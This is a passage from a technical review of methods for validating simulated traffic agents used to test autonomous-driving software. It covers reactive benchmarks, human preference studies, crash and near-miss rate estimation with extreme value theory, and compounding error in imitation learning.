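A third condition would help separate the causes. The test vehicle could follow its recorded path without being controlled by the model. If SMART's collision rate stayed near 0.0125, the model's loss of control over the test vehicle would matter little by itself, and the unusual paths would account for most of the rise. If the rate rose sharply even on the recorded path, the model would be relying on its ability to coordinate the test vehicle with the others. Even that result wouldn't distinguish causal confusion from inexperience. When a simulated car fails to brake for an early merge, the model may have learned that vehicles on the ramp wait for the car,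 or its training data may not have included a merge like this one.

There is also no human rate to compare with 0.1419. Zhang and colleagues take the drop in collisions from log replay as a sign that the conflicts are solvable, but it doesn't show that every collision is avoidable. Volunteers could provide a rough reference rate by driving the surrounding cars in a sample of the scenes in a driving simulator.

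### Avoiding a crash and reacting like a person

ReactSim-Bench measures whether the simulated vehicles around the test vehicle stay safe and obey the rules. Its fault rule excludes collisions in which the simulated vehicle has stopped or the test vehicle is behind it. A simulated vehicle that stops in the middle of the road therefore can't be at fault, and none of the seven measures rewards progress.

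An agent can also avoid a crash by moving in a way that no real car could. Zhang and colleagues count an acceleration or braking rate above 6 m/s² as infeasible. SMART exceeded this limit in 9.74% of steps, compared with 0.16% for log replay and 0.01% for VBD. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these steps occurred while an agent was avoiding the test vehicle, but SMART's higher rate is still a good reason not to rank it above VBD on collisions alone.

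Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, ran driving software in 288 difficult scenes and compared the reactions of 1,715 surrounding vehicles with those of the same vehicles in the log. For each braking or acceleration, they measured the time to collision when it began and its peak strength. In World Engine, an existing simulator, the distribution of these times to collision overlapped 95% with the log, but that of peak accelerations overlapped only 58%. The median peak was 4.7 m/s², about twice the 2.3 m/s² in the log.

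World Engine's drivers probably brake too hard. They braked harder than the drivers in the log, although the similar times to collision at the start suggest that the danger was similar. The log isn't a perfect reference, because the software didn't drive exactly as the recording vehicle had, and harder braking could be the right response to more dangerous driving.

This matters for safety tests because software that cuts in too closely will look safer among drivers who brake twice as hard as people do. A car braking at 4.7 m/s² stops from 15 m/s in 24 m, while one braking at 2.3 m/s² needs 49 m. Hu and colleagues' own model came much closer to the log, with an overlap of 87% on peak acceleration, but they had trained it with a reward for matching these same measures, so the result largely reflects calibration.

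A simulated driver can also react too early. *CaFe* (2026) covers simulators where a user gives one vehicle a written instruction, such as to cut in ahead of another. If the instruction influences the other drivers, they may make room before the vehicle starts to cut in. The proposed test runs the scene twice, keeping the instructed vehicle's motion the same but changing its private instruction. Any systematic change in the other drivers' behaviour must come from information that real drivers wouldn't have. The test doesn't require recorded human driving for comparison, because the correct difference is zero. It can prove that a simulator leaks information, but passing it doesn't show that the drivers react well to what they can see.

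### Asking people to judge the altered scenes

Since there is no recording of the right response, some researchers ask people which response looks right. Two studies from November 2026 did this with models that generate video as seen from the test vehicle's camera. In *BirdDreams*, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed each of 25 participants 15 pairs of videos, drawn from a pool of 119. Both videos in a pair began with the same images and showed the same altered manoeuvre by the test vehicle. One came from BirdDreams, which generates a view from above along with the camera view, and the other from a model that generates only the camera view.

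Participants were told that a crash is a realistic outcome if the manoeuvre leaves no time to avoid it. This is a sensible precaution against rewarding agents that always avoid a crash. Participants preferred the surrounding traffic in BirdDreams in 57% of the 375 comparisons and the other model's in 24%, and the remaining 19% were ties.

Participants marked faults only in the video they did not prefer. They marked a missing reaction in about 33% of the rival's losing videos and 46% of BirdDreams' losing videos. As a share of all comparisons, the figure was higher for the rival (19%, against 11% for BirdDreams) because the rival lost far more often. BirdDreams seems to owe much of its lead to fewer vehicles that teleported, slid or drove on the wrong side.

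Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more lopsided result in *ReactDrive*. Viewers compared the ReactDrive model with five others in 623 blinded pairs, again with the same history and altered manoeuvre. They preferred ReactDrive for the reactions of other road users in 96.0% of pairs and for visual quality in 91.8%. It therefore also won on visual quality in at least 547 of the 598 pairs it won on reactions. Even if viewers judged the two separately, a distorted car or a truck that appears from nowhere makes a good reaction hard to see.

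ReactDrive also computes the surrounding vehicles' movements from the test vehicle's entire future path, so a car could begin to make room before the test vehicle starts to change lanes. Viewers might well mistake this for considerate driving, so a variant of the CaFe test would be a better way to detect it. The tester would give the model two paths that are identical for the first two seconds and then diverge, and check whether the other vehicles behave differently during those two seconds.

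Human judgement is good evidence against obviously absurd behaviour, but much weaker evidence on details such as whether a driver brakes half a second late, because people watching a video may not notice the delay or know what is usual. Preferences are also relative, so a 96% preference for one model could mean that it is excellent or that the others are terrible.

Including real traffic would help with both problems. The tester could show viewers recorded and simulated cut-ins in the same plain overhead view and ask which are real. The tester could also delay the braking in a recorded reaction by half a second. If viewers can't tell the delayed version from the original, their approval of altered scenes is weak evidence that the timing is realistic.

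### Matching recorded scenes

A tester can also estimate the missing response from other recordings. For example, to learn how a following driver responds when the car ahead brakes without an obvious reason, the tester collects scenes with nearly the same speeds, gap, road and signal state. The car ahead brakes in only some of these scenes. The difference in the following drivers' behavior between the scenes with braking and those without estimates the effect of braking. The simulated agents should show about the same difference when the tester makes the car ahead brake or carry on.

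If $h$ stands for everything the tester matches on, the calculation is

$$P(b\mid do(a))=\sum_h P(b\mid a,h)\,P(h).$$

It is valid only if $h$ includes everything that influences both drivers, and if both actions occur in each kind of scene. In the earlier example of a driver waiting to turn left, 40% turn in front of a slowing car on green and 90% do so on yellow. Matching on the signal colour would separate these two rates, but it requires a log that records signal states.

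*DriveDNA* (2026) shows how much a match depends on the variables chosen. It contains 14,868 pairs of recorded driving periods, matched by conditions for research on recognising drivers by their style. The matching used only data from the car's internal network, so an image model checked the results against the camera pictures. Matched pairs agreed on road type 1.68 times as often as random pairs, on traffic density 1.21 times as often, and on weather, which the matching ignored, 1.07 times as often. These matches are reasonable for comparing styles, but a test of reactions would need far closer agreement on the surrounding traffic.

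*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) searches the Waymo data for road users in similar surroundings. It uses the matches to transfer one driver's behaviour into another scene, then checks the altered scene for collisions, departures from the road and general driving quality. The same search could group drivers in similar surroundings for a test of reactions, although scenes that a neural network rates as similar may still differ in whatever made the drivers act.

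Scenes that match in a log may still differ in their vehicle lights, and this difference probably matters. Hu and colleagues ran their 288 scenes with and without working brake lights and turn signals on the surrounding vehicles. The path of one driving program changed by more than 10 cm in 24.3% of scenes, and that of another in 21.5%. If human drivers also respond to lights, a log that records vehicles only as boxes leaves out a cause of their behaviour.

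Close matches are also scarce, so estimates based on them can be imprecise. If 80% of drivers yield in 50 independent scenes, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Matching is therefore most promising for common events such as ordinary braking and lane changes. When it works, it provides an estimate of how often real drivers respond in each way, which collision counts and human judges can't provide.

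Exact matches exist only in simulators. *BranchDrive* (2026) describes a dataset collected in the CARLA simulator. An expert program first drives a whole route, then the collection software returns to the moment just before the expert responded to a hazard and tries other actions from there. Even so, *BranchDrive* uses the term "matched intervention rollout" because it doesn't claim that the restored state is exactly the same.

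Data from programmed cars can't show how people react, but they could be used to test a training method for causal confusion. A researcher could program which cars yield, train a model only on recordings of them, and then force one car to go. If the model gets the yielding wrong here, where the right answer is known, there is little reason to trust the same method with real traffic.

### Do driving programs rank differently in different traffic?

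A developer who only wants to choose between two driving programs may not need perfectly realistic traffic. If the same program performs better with very different kinds of simulated drivers, the choice probably doesn't depend on which kind is most realistic.

In May 2026, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues) tested five planners against eight kinds of traffic. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane. The table shows two planners' scores in 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, on a scale from 0 to 100. One planner, PDM, tries 15 simple car-following plans at each step and picks the best. The other, the self-play planner, learned by driving among copies of itself. The likelihood column gives the traffic's own score on the 2024 version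 of WOSAC.

| Traffic | Likelihood | PDM | Self-play planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.67 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-play agents | 0.64 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Log replay | 0.80 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 0.69 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal | 0.70 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Mixture of the last three | 0.69 | 51.6 | 55.4 |

PDM beats the self-play planner in the first four kinds of traffic and loses to it in the other four. The losses are not fully independent, because the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers all come from one network with different reward settings. The self-play planner's lead in normal traffic is only 1.7 points, but its lead of nearly five points in cautious traffic is several times the variation between its training runs. PDM can't change lanes, and drivers who keep yielding tend to block its way.

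The likelihood scores aren't enough to decide which ranking to believe. SMART has the highest score among the traffic models that react, and PDM ranks first in SMART's traffic. But ReactSim-Bench shows that SMART's good fit to the log doesn't carry over to vehicles it doesn't control. A developer can therefore learn from the reversal that the choice between these planners depends on how people react, but not which traffic reacts as people do.

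Scores vary with the traffic even more than rankings do. PDM scores 16 points lower in cautious traffic than in IDM traffic, a drop nearly three times its lead over the self-play planner in IDM traffic. A fixed pass mark for driving software would mean little unless the traffic were also specified.

Some conclusions hold across all eight kinds of traffic. In 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions, the self-play planner beats PDM in every kind. In the random scenes, a combination of the two planners always comes first, although it has an advantage because it chooses some of its actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula. Agreement across all eight would still be misleading if they shared an error. For example, the benchmark doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists always replay the log.

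Varying the traffic also reveals when software has adapted to one kind of driver. During training, the self-play planner's at-fault collision rate fell almost to zero among drivers like itself. Among IDM cars, the rate remained about ten times as high, and 100 billion training steps did not close the gap.

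## Comparison with recorded crash and near-miss rates

Developers can measure how often simulated road users crash with each other before using the simulator to measure how often their driving software crashes. If the simulated road users' crash rate is close to that of real drivers on similar roads, the software's measured crash rate is more credible. This check is demanding because driving logs contain almost no crashes for a model to copy. Crash records are also more independent than a held-out log because they don't come from the vehicles and labelling software that produced the training data.

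*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a human-driver crash rate of 3.00 per million miles, taken from Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. At that rate, 1,000 hours of recorded city traffic would contain about one crash, even with 20 vehicles always in view, averaging 20 mph.

Official records miss many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can register every contact between the boxes that represent road users. A realistic simulator should therefore produce somewhat more crashes than the records show.

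### How much driving a crash rate takes

If crashes are independent of one another, the number in $D$ miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is the rate per mile:

$$P(n\text{ crashes})=\frac{e^{-\lambda D}(\lambda D)^n}{n!}$$

At the Michigan rate, a million miles should contain three crashes, and the chance of none is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A million simulated miles without a crash would therefore be only borderline evidence that the simulated drivers are too safe. The standard error of a rate measured from $n$ crashes is about $1/\sqrt n$ of the rate, so a tester needs 100 crashes, or 33 million miles, to reduce the error to 10%.

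Importance sampling reduces the mileage. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain, the tester makes dangerous events more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight:

$$P(\text{crash})\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is one simulated run, $p$ is its probability in ordinary simulated traffic and $q$ is its probability in the altered traffic. If a driver normally pulls out in front of another car once in 30,000 opportunities and the tester raises this to once in ten, each crash that follows counts as 1/3,000 of a crash.

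Importance sampling weights correct for the altered frequencies but not for errors in $p$. If the simulated drivers run red lights ten times too often, the estimate still converges to the wrong crash rate, though in fewer runs than ordinary simulation would need.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme value theory uses them to estimate how often crashes happen. The tester records the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter between two vehicles and keeps the encounters in which it fell below a threshold $c$. Let $y=c-\text{TTC}$ be the amount by which a near miss goes beyond the threshold. If the threshold is strict enough, $y$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

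$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far near misses typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly they become rarer as they get more extreme. If $\xi$ is negative, the distribution gives zero probability to values of $y$ above $\sigma/|\xi|$.

At a crash, the TTC is zero and $y$ equals $c$. If the tester sees $n$ near misses in $t$ hours and a year has $T$ hours, the expected number of crashes a year is

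$$N=n\,R\,\frac{T}{t},\qquad R=\left(1+\frac{\xi c}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

With a threshold of 0.8 seconds, $\sigma=0.21$ and $\xi=-0.15$, $R$ is 0.0035, so about one near miss in 280 would end in a crash.

The method needs no crash data, but it assumes that near misses are independent and come from the same distribution. A single sudden stop can violate independence by causing several near misses in one queue. The threshold also has to be strict enough for the formula to hold while leaving enough near misses to fit it. Testers usually choose the threshold at the point on a plot where the estimates stop changing.

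The most important assumption is that the same process produces near misses and crashes, with crashes as its most extreme outcomes. If most near misses involve attentive drivers who brake a little late, while most crashes involve drivers who never look up, near misses may be of little use for predicting crashes.

Small errors in the fit can also greatly change the estimated crash rate. With a threshold of 1.4 seconds and $\sigma=0.40$, changing the shape parameter from −0.25 to −0.28 lowers the estimate from one crash in about 4,100 near misses to one in 1.2 million.

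### Five junctions in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied this method to five four-arm junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They wanted to know whether a simulator could predict crashes at a junction without any recordings of how people drive there. Planners would need such predictions for a junction that hasn't been built.

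The learned simulator was TorchDriveSim, whose driver model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The rule-based one was SUMO, using the Wiedemann car-following model at its default settings. Both used weekday morning peak traffic volumes, and both passed the usual GEH test at every junction. The researchers ran each simulator five times per junction, simulating one hour each time. They ran the learned model in ten-second segments because its developers had optimised it for scenes of up to 20 seconds. One simulated hour took about ten hours to compute.

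The simulated traffic was compared with field data that other researchers had collected at signalised junctions. The learned model matched the field data more closely than the Wiedemann model did on both time to collision (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.025, against 0.106) and speed (0.096, against 0.292). This is fair evidence that its traffic was more realistic overall, although the field data did not come from the Leeds junctions. However, the learned model produced no speeds above 10 m/s (22 mph), which real drivers do reach.

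The learned cars were almost always turning slightly, whereas the Wiedemann cars had a turning rate of exactly zero 77% of the time. The researchers consider the small fluctuations more human, but they had no field data on turning to compare them with.

To predict crashes, they fitted the generalised Pareto distribution in two ways. In the unpooled version, they fitted it to each of the five simulated hours separately and averaged the predictions. In the pooled version, they fitted it once to the near misses from all five hours combined. The table compares the learned simulator's predictions with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023 at four of the junctions. The last column shows the crashes that happened in the simulation itself, scaled up.

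| Junction | Recorded crashes per year | 95% interval | Unpooled prediction | Pooled prediction | From simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

At junction a, which had one recorded crash a year, the pooled and unpooled predictions both fell inside the interval. In total, the unpooled predictions fell inside the interval at all five junctions and the pooled predictions at three. Liu, Prato and Markkula conclude that learned simulators are promising for predicting crashes from near misses, but that the crashes they simulate are not yet realistic.

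### How much the agreement is worth

The simulator's score of five out of five is weak evidence of accuracy because the intervals are very wide. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years. Junction b had three crashes in that time, which is compatible with any true rate from 0.21 to 2.92 a year. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. Predicting one crash a year for every junction would have given an average error of 0.53, lower than the simulator's 0.61 unpooled and 0.56 pooled.

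Such a guess requires information about roughly how common crashes are, which the simulator was not given. Both versions also correctly identified the most dangerous junction, d, where eight of the 17 crashes happened. This is some evidence that the near misses carry information about risk, but one correct choice out of five could easily be luck.

Pooling the data lowered the prediction at junction b from 1.79 to 0.01. Pooling gives each fit about five times as much data, which should make it more reliable, but a change this large is a warning sign. The average of five separate predictions can depend almost entirely on one simulated hour in which the fitted tail happened to reach further. At junction c, the pooled fit had a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a tail that ended about 1.3 seconds beyond it, so the formula gave crashes there a probability of zero.

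Liu, Prato and Markkula may also have left the number of near misses, $n$, out of their calculation. It is missing from their printed formula for annual crashes, $R\times T/t$, and their results suggest that they did not use it. The pooled fit at junction d has the values used in the example above, with $R=0.0035$. A single near miss in five hours would then give $0.0035\times 8{,}760/5$, or about six crashes a year, already more than the reported 2.11. Rounding in the published values explains only part of the difference, and a fit of this kind normally uses dozens of near misses. If $n$ was left out, the corrected predictions would be many times higher, and the agreement with the police records would be a coincidence.

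The researchers simulated the morning peak and scaled the result to all 8,760 hours of the year, including nights when the junctions are nearly empty, which also pushes the predictions up. Even a perfect model of the peak hour would predict too many crashes this way.

The comparison with the rule-based simulator is also weaker than it appears from the summary figures. At four of the five junctions, the Wiedemann model's fitted shape parameter was below −1, where the standard fitting method becomes unreliable, so the researchers excluded those predictions. The model's average error of 0.67 therefore comes from junction c alone, where it predicted zero crashes, the same as the learned model's pooled prediction.

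The failed fits still count against the rule-based simulator, because its lowest TTC values formed separate clusters instead of a smooth tail. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the Wiedemann model with the IDM. But earlier studies made useful predictions with the Wiedemann model after calibrating it on recordings of the same junctions. The Leeds results therefore favour a learned model over an uncalibrated rule-based one, which is a fair comparison for a junction that hasn't been built and so has no recordings to calibrate on.

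### The learned simulator's own crashes

One crash in five simulated hours corresponds to 8,760/5 = 1,752 crashes a year, so counting crashes over five hours can only give a rate of zero or one far above the rate at any of these junctions. Even a perfect simulation of junction d would have no crashes in more than 99.8% of five-hour tests, so the zeros aren't evidence of a fault.

The other results are evidence that the simulation produces too many crashes. If junction c has 0.67 crashes a year, the chance of seeing any in five hours is about 1 in 2,600. The rate of 47,304 a year at junction d is based on 27 simulated crashes, which is far too many to be explained by chance. More simulation would measure the excess more precisely but wouldn't remove it, and it would be very slow. If crashes happened at the recorded rate, it would take 37 simulated years to see 100 at junction d, or about 375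 years of computing at the speed of this study.

These crashes also cast doubt on the extrapolation from near misses. At junction d, the pooled fit predicts 2.11 crashes a year, but the simulator that produced the near misses generated crashes at more than 20,000 times that rate. In this simulator, crashes are not just the extreme end of the near misses. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute the unrealistic crashes to the lack of crashes in the training data. They may be right that the model has learned human near misses but not human crashes. Its near misses could then still predict real crashes, provided that real crashes are the extreme end of real near misses. The study doesn't test this assumption separately, and the 17 recorded crashes are too few to confirm it.

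### A crash rate fitted to crash data

The closest match between simulated and recorded crash rates comes from a University of Michigan simulator of Mcity, a test site in Ann Arbor with junctions, roundabouts and a main road. Its simulated road users crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, present this as "confirming the fidelity" of the simulated environment.

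The simulated drivers follow the IDM and a rule-based lane-changing model, which by themselves don't produce realistic crashes. The group therefore added human error by giving every driver a small probability, at each time step, of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. Liu, Yan and colleagues set these probabilities using the same five years of Michigan crash data, so that the crash rate, crash types and crash locations would match the records.

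The match therefore reflects calibration and isn't evidence that the simulator can predict a crash rate it wasn't given. The target rate is also less precise than the 2% difference suggests. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, which is 38% lower.

A model with the right crash rate can still have the wrong kind of drivers. The rate is a product of two factors:

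$$\text{crashes per mile}=\text{errors per mile}\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{error})$$

Suppose real drivers overlook something important once every 1,000 miles and 0.3% of these errors end in a crash. That gives three crashes per million miles. Simulated drivers who make ten times as many errors, each a tenth as likely to end in a crash, would have the same crash rate. But driving software tested among them would face ten times as many errors as on real roads, and the errors would be less dangerous.

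Near-miss rates could help separate these cases, as long as the developers hadn't also fitted the simulator to them. Developers could also set the error probabilities using crashes at junctions and then test whether the simulator predicts the crash rate at roundabouts. A test against crash data from the same state a year later would be much easier to pass, since the statewide rate is unlikely to change much.

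The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The group used the simulator to test Autoware, an open-source driving program, and estimated that it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even a tenfold error in the background traffic probably wouldn't change the conclusion that this version was far less safe than people. The same error would make the result useless for software that is 20% safer or more dangerous than people.

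### Crash types supplied in advance

Other researchers generate crashes directly instead of waiting for them to happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a system that turns ordinary recorded scenes into crashes. A model that processes images and text is given US statistics on how common each type of crash is, and it chooses a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The system then searches a library of reconstructed crashes for a similar one and steers the chosen vehicle towards the same pattern of movement.

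Peng, Guo and colleagues compare the resulting mix of crash types with real crashes. The total variation distance is 9.3%, meaning that 9.3% of crashes would have to change category for the two distributions to match. Without the scene-reading model, the distance rises to 28.1%. But that model had access to the real statistics, so the improvement partly measures how well the system follows its instructions. Removing the whole model also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the statistics and how much from reading the scene.

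The same applies to behaviour before impact. Emergency responses such as hard braking take up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision in real crashes, compared with 22% in CrashSim and 12% in CrashSim without the crash library. The library helps, but it comes from the same kind of crash data that the researchers use as the reference, and the system penalises responses that start at a different time from those in the chosen example. A better test would be to build the library from half of the crashes and compare the results with the other half.

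Even with real examples to follow, CrashSim's vehicles spend too little time in emergency responses. CrashSim also generates too many lane-change crashes, because the original scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes. Since it steers vehicles into collisions, its output can't be used to estimate how often crashes would happen in normal driving.

### Rear-end crashes weighted to match a reference

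In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) took more care to build a representative reference. US crash investigations cover only crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, German reconstructions cover only crashes with injuries, and recordings from volunteers' cars include few severe crashes. The researchers therefore combined these sources and weighted them to represent US rear-end crashes of every severity.

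They then simulated a driver following another car. The driver model combines a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a model of when people brake, including the effect of looking away from the road. They kept 5,000 of the simulations that ended in a crash and weighted them so that speeds, distances, braking and other quantities matched the reference data.

After this weighting, only two of 61 Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests comparing the same quantities with the same reference showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about three such results if every distribution matched. But the weighting was designed to produce this agreement, so the test results are only weak evidence for the driver model.

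The more revealing of the two failures involves real crashes in which both cars are standing still and the driver behind pulls away into the car in front. The simulation had too few of these crashes at short distances, with a KS statistic of 0.50. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues explain that their simulated driver doesn't set off unless there is enough room ahead. Weighting can't fix this, because it only changes the importance of crashes the model can produce.

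The comparison of crash severity comes closer to validation. The researchers defined severity as the sudden change in the front car's speed, calculated it from each simulated impact, and did not use it in the final weighting. Its distribution did not differ significantly from the reference ($p=0.27$). However, the check is only partly independent, because the reference values for severity had already helped to determine the weights of the real crashes from which the simulation took its starting conditions.

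The comparison is imprecise. The reference data contain only 130 crashes, so even a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12 was not significant. A developer who wants to estimate injuries would need an equivalence test with a margin based on how injury risk rises with crash severity.

### Predicting crashes from extreme accelerations

A crash rate is better evidence when researchers fit the model only to ordinary driving and then use it to predict crashes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They object that an earlier simulator reached a reasonable crash rate only after its developers scaled down the number of crashes by several orders of magnitude.

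They trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration. They then studied how far the recorded acceleration was from the mean, measured in predicted standard deviations. If $s$ is this distance, they find that its distribution follows a shifted power law:

$$P(|S|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k},\qquad a>0,\ k<0$$

The formula fits recordings of human and automated driving from several countries with an average $R^2$ of about 0.97. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues, a normal distribution underestimates the frequency of deviations of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. If they are right, simulators that draw driving errors from a normal distribution will produce far too few dangerous ones.

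Part of this difference probably comes from the neural network. If its predicted standard deviations were correct, the scaled deviations would have a standard deviation of 1. For the Waymo data, the published values ($a=4.111$, $k=-0.230$) imply a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the network seems to have underestimated the variation. A normal distribution with this standard deviation puts 1.6% of scaled deviations beyond five, compared with 3.1% for the power law. That is only a factor of two, but beyond ten the power law gives about 0.5% and the normal distribution about 1 in 700,000.

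The model also assumes that the distribution of scaled deviations is the same in every situation, but a driver may be more likely to look at a phone on an empty road than behind a braking lorry. Crashes happen when errors coincide with danger, so a model can produce the right number of extreme accelerations overall but at the wrong moments. An extreme acceleration that lasts a tenth of a second also barely changes a car's position, whereas a distracted driver may fail to brake for several seconds.

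Chen, Huang and colleagues report that simulations with the power law produce crash rates consistent with real statistics without later correction. This is a better kind of evidence than the Michigan match, because the model was not fitted to a crash rate. Its strength depends on the number of simulated crashes. Three crashes in a million miles would not differ significantly from any true rate between about 0.6 and 8.8 per million. A tester would need at least 68 crashes, or about 23 million miles at that rate, to show that a simulated rate is within 20% of the human one, even if the two rates came out equal.

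## Tests in new places and over longer periods

A developer may want to test driving software in a city where nobody has recorded any traffic, or in simulations that last minutes instead of eight seconds. Either use takes the simulated agents beyond their training data. "Unseen" can mean at least five things, and each calls for a different test:

| What is new | What the tester keeps out of training |
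|---|---|
| Scenes on familiar streets | Some of the recorded drives |
| The city | Every recording from that city |
| The road layout | Every junction of that type, such as all roundabouts |
| The length of the simulation | Nothing, but the run lasts longer than the training clips |
| The event | Every example of it, such as a driver running a red light |

The usual test on held-out logs covers only the first row.

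### What a random split leaves out

In a random split, the tester shuffles the recorded scenes and sets some aside, so the training and test scenes come from the same streets.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how similar training and test sets can be. They randomly split 4,000 scenes from the Singapore part of nuPlan into 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. All the scenes came from one district, so both sets covered the same road network. They then used a classifier to distinguish training scenes from test scenes by nine traffic features, such as the number of vehicles, their speed and their spacing. Its chance of ranking a random test scene above a random training scene was 50.1%, no better than guessing. This result is expected from a fair random split, but it means that a good test score is no evidence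 about streets with different traffic.

The test is weaker still if clips from one drive end up in both the training and test sets. Each 20-second segment in the Waymo dataset yields five or six overlapping scenes. Suppose a tester shuffled the scenes individually and used 80% for training. If a test scene had four others from its segment, the probability that at least one of them was in the training set would be $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%. The model could then have trained on a clip that includes the future it has to produce, and it would look excellent if it had memorised that clip. The classifier wouldn't detect this, because clips from the same drive only make the two sets more alike.

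The remedy is to assign each whole drive to either the training set or the test set. If the fleet passes the same junction every day, holding out whole junctions is safer, since roadworks or a parked lorry can stay in place for weeks.

### How small mistakes build up

A simulated car can get into situations that are rare in its training data, even if it stays on the same street. Suppose it drifts 20 cm towards the kerb. Recorded drivers rarely get that close, so the model has few examples of what to do there, and its next move is likely to be worse. The car then drifts further, into positions with even fewer examples. Researchers call this process compounding error.

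Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

Here $J(\hat\pi)$ is the model's expected total cost over $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the same quantity for the expert it imitates. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the model chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert reaches. The result assumes each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and applies to plain imitation, in which the model trains only on situations the expert reaches.

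To see where the square comes from, suppose a car leaves its lane with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never finds its way back. A mistake at the first step spoils all $T$ steps, while a mistake at the last step spoils only one. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore about

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With ten steps a second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, the expected number of bad steps per run is:

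| | 8 seconds (80 steps) | 60 seconds (600 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 0.64 | 36 |
| Car that never recovers | 0.32 | 18 |
| Upper limit if a mistake costs at most ten steps | 0.08 | 0.6 |

If a simulated car never recovers after leaving its lane, a 60-second run has about 56 times as many steps outside the lane as an eight-second run, though it has only 7.5 times as many steps in total. Fewer than one car in 100 leaves its lane within eight seconds, so a tester could easily overlook the problem in the shorter run.

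The last row uses a second result from Ross and colleagues, who show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Here $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, which can't be measured from a held-out log. In their training method, the model drives, the expert says what to do in the situations that arise, and the answers are added to the training data. Doing this for simulated traffic would mean asking people how they would recover from trouble that a faulty model had got into, because the logs don't contain the answers.

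Quadratic growth is a worst case, though some problems reach it. The result also assumes that the expert's action is the only correct one, which is often untrue in driving.

Newer theory is less reassuring for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that is stable by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes milder growth for discrete actions, and cites work in which a different training loss may remove the harmful effect of length. Many traffic models choose from a fixed list of half-second movements, but the simulated road users move through continuous space, so it isn't obvious which result applies and developers have to measure the growth.

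*FlowSim* (2026) contains one such measurement, from a simulator for testing driving software. When the simulator used each predicted scene as the input for the next prediction, its error rose from 0.38 m to 0.58 m by the fourth step. When it predicted each moment directly from a recorded scene, the error stayed between 0.49 m and 0.52 m. This is good evidence that reusing predictions makes the error grow. Direct prediction is a limited solution, however, because it needs a recorded scene to start from.

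### Sixty seconds of traffic

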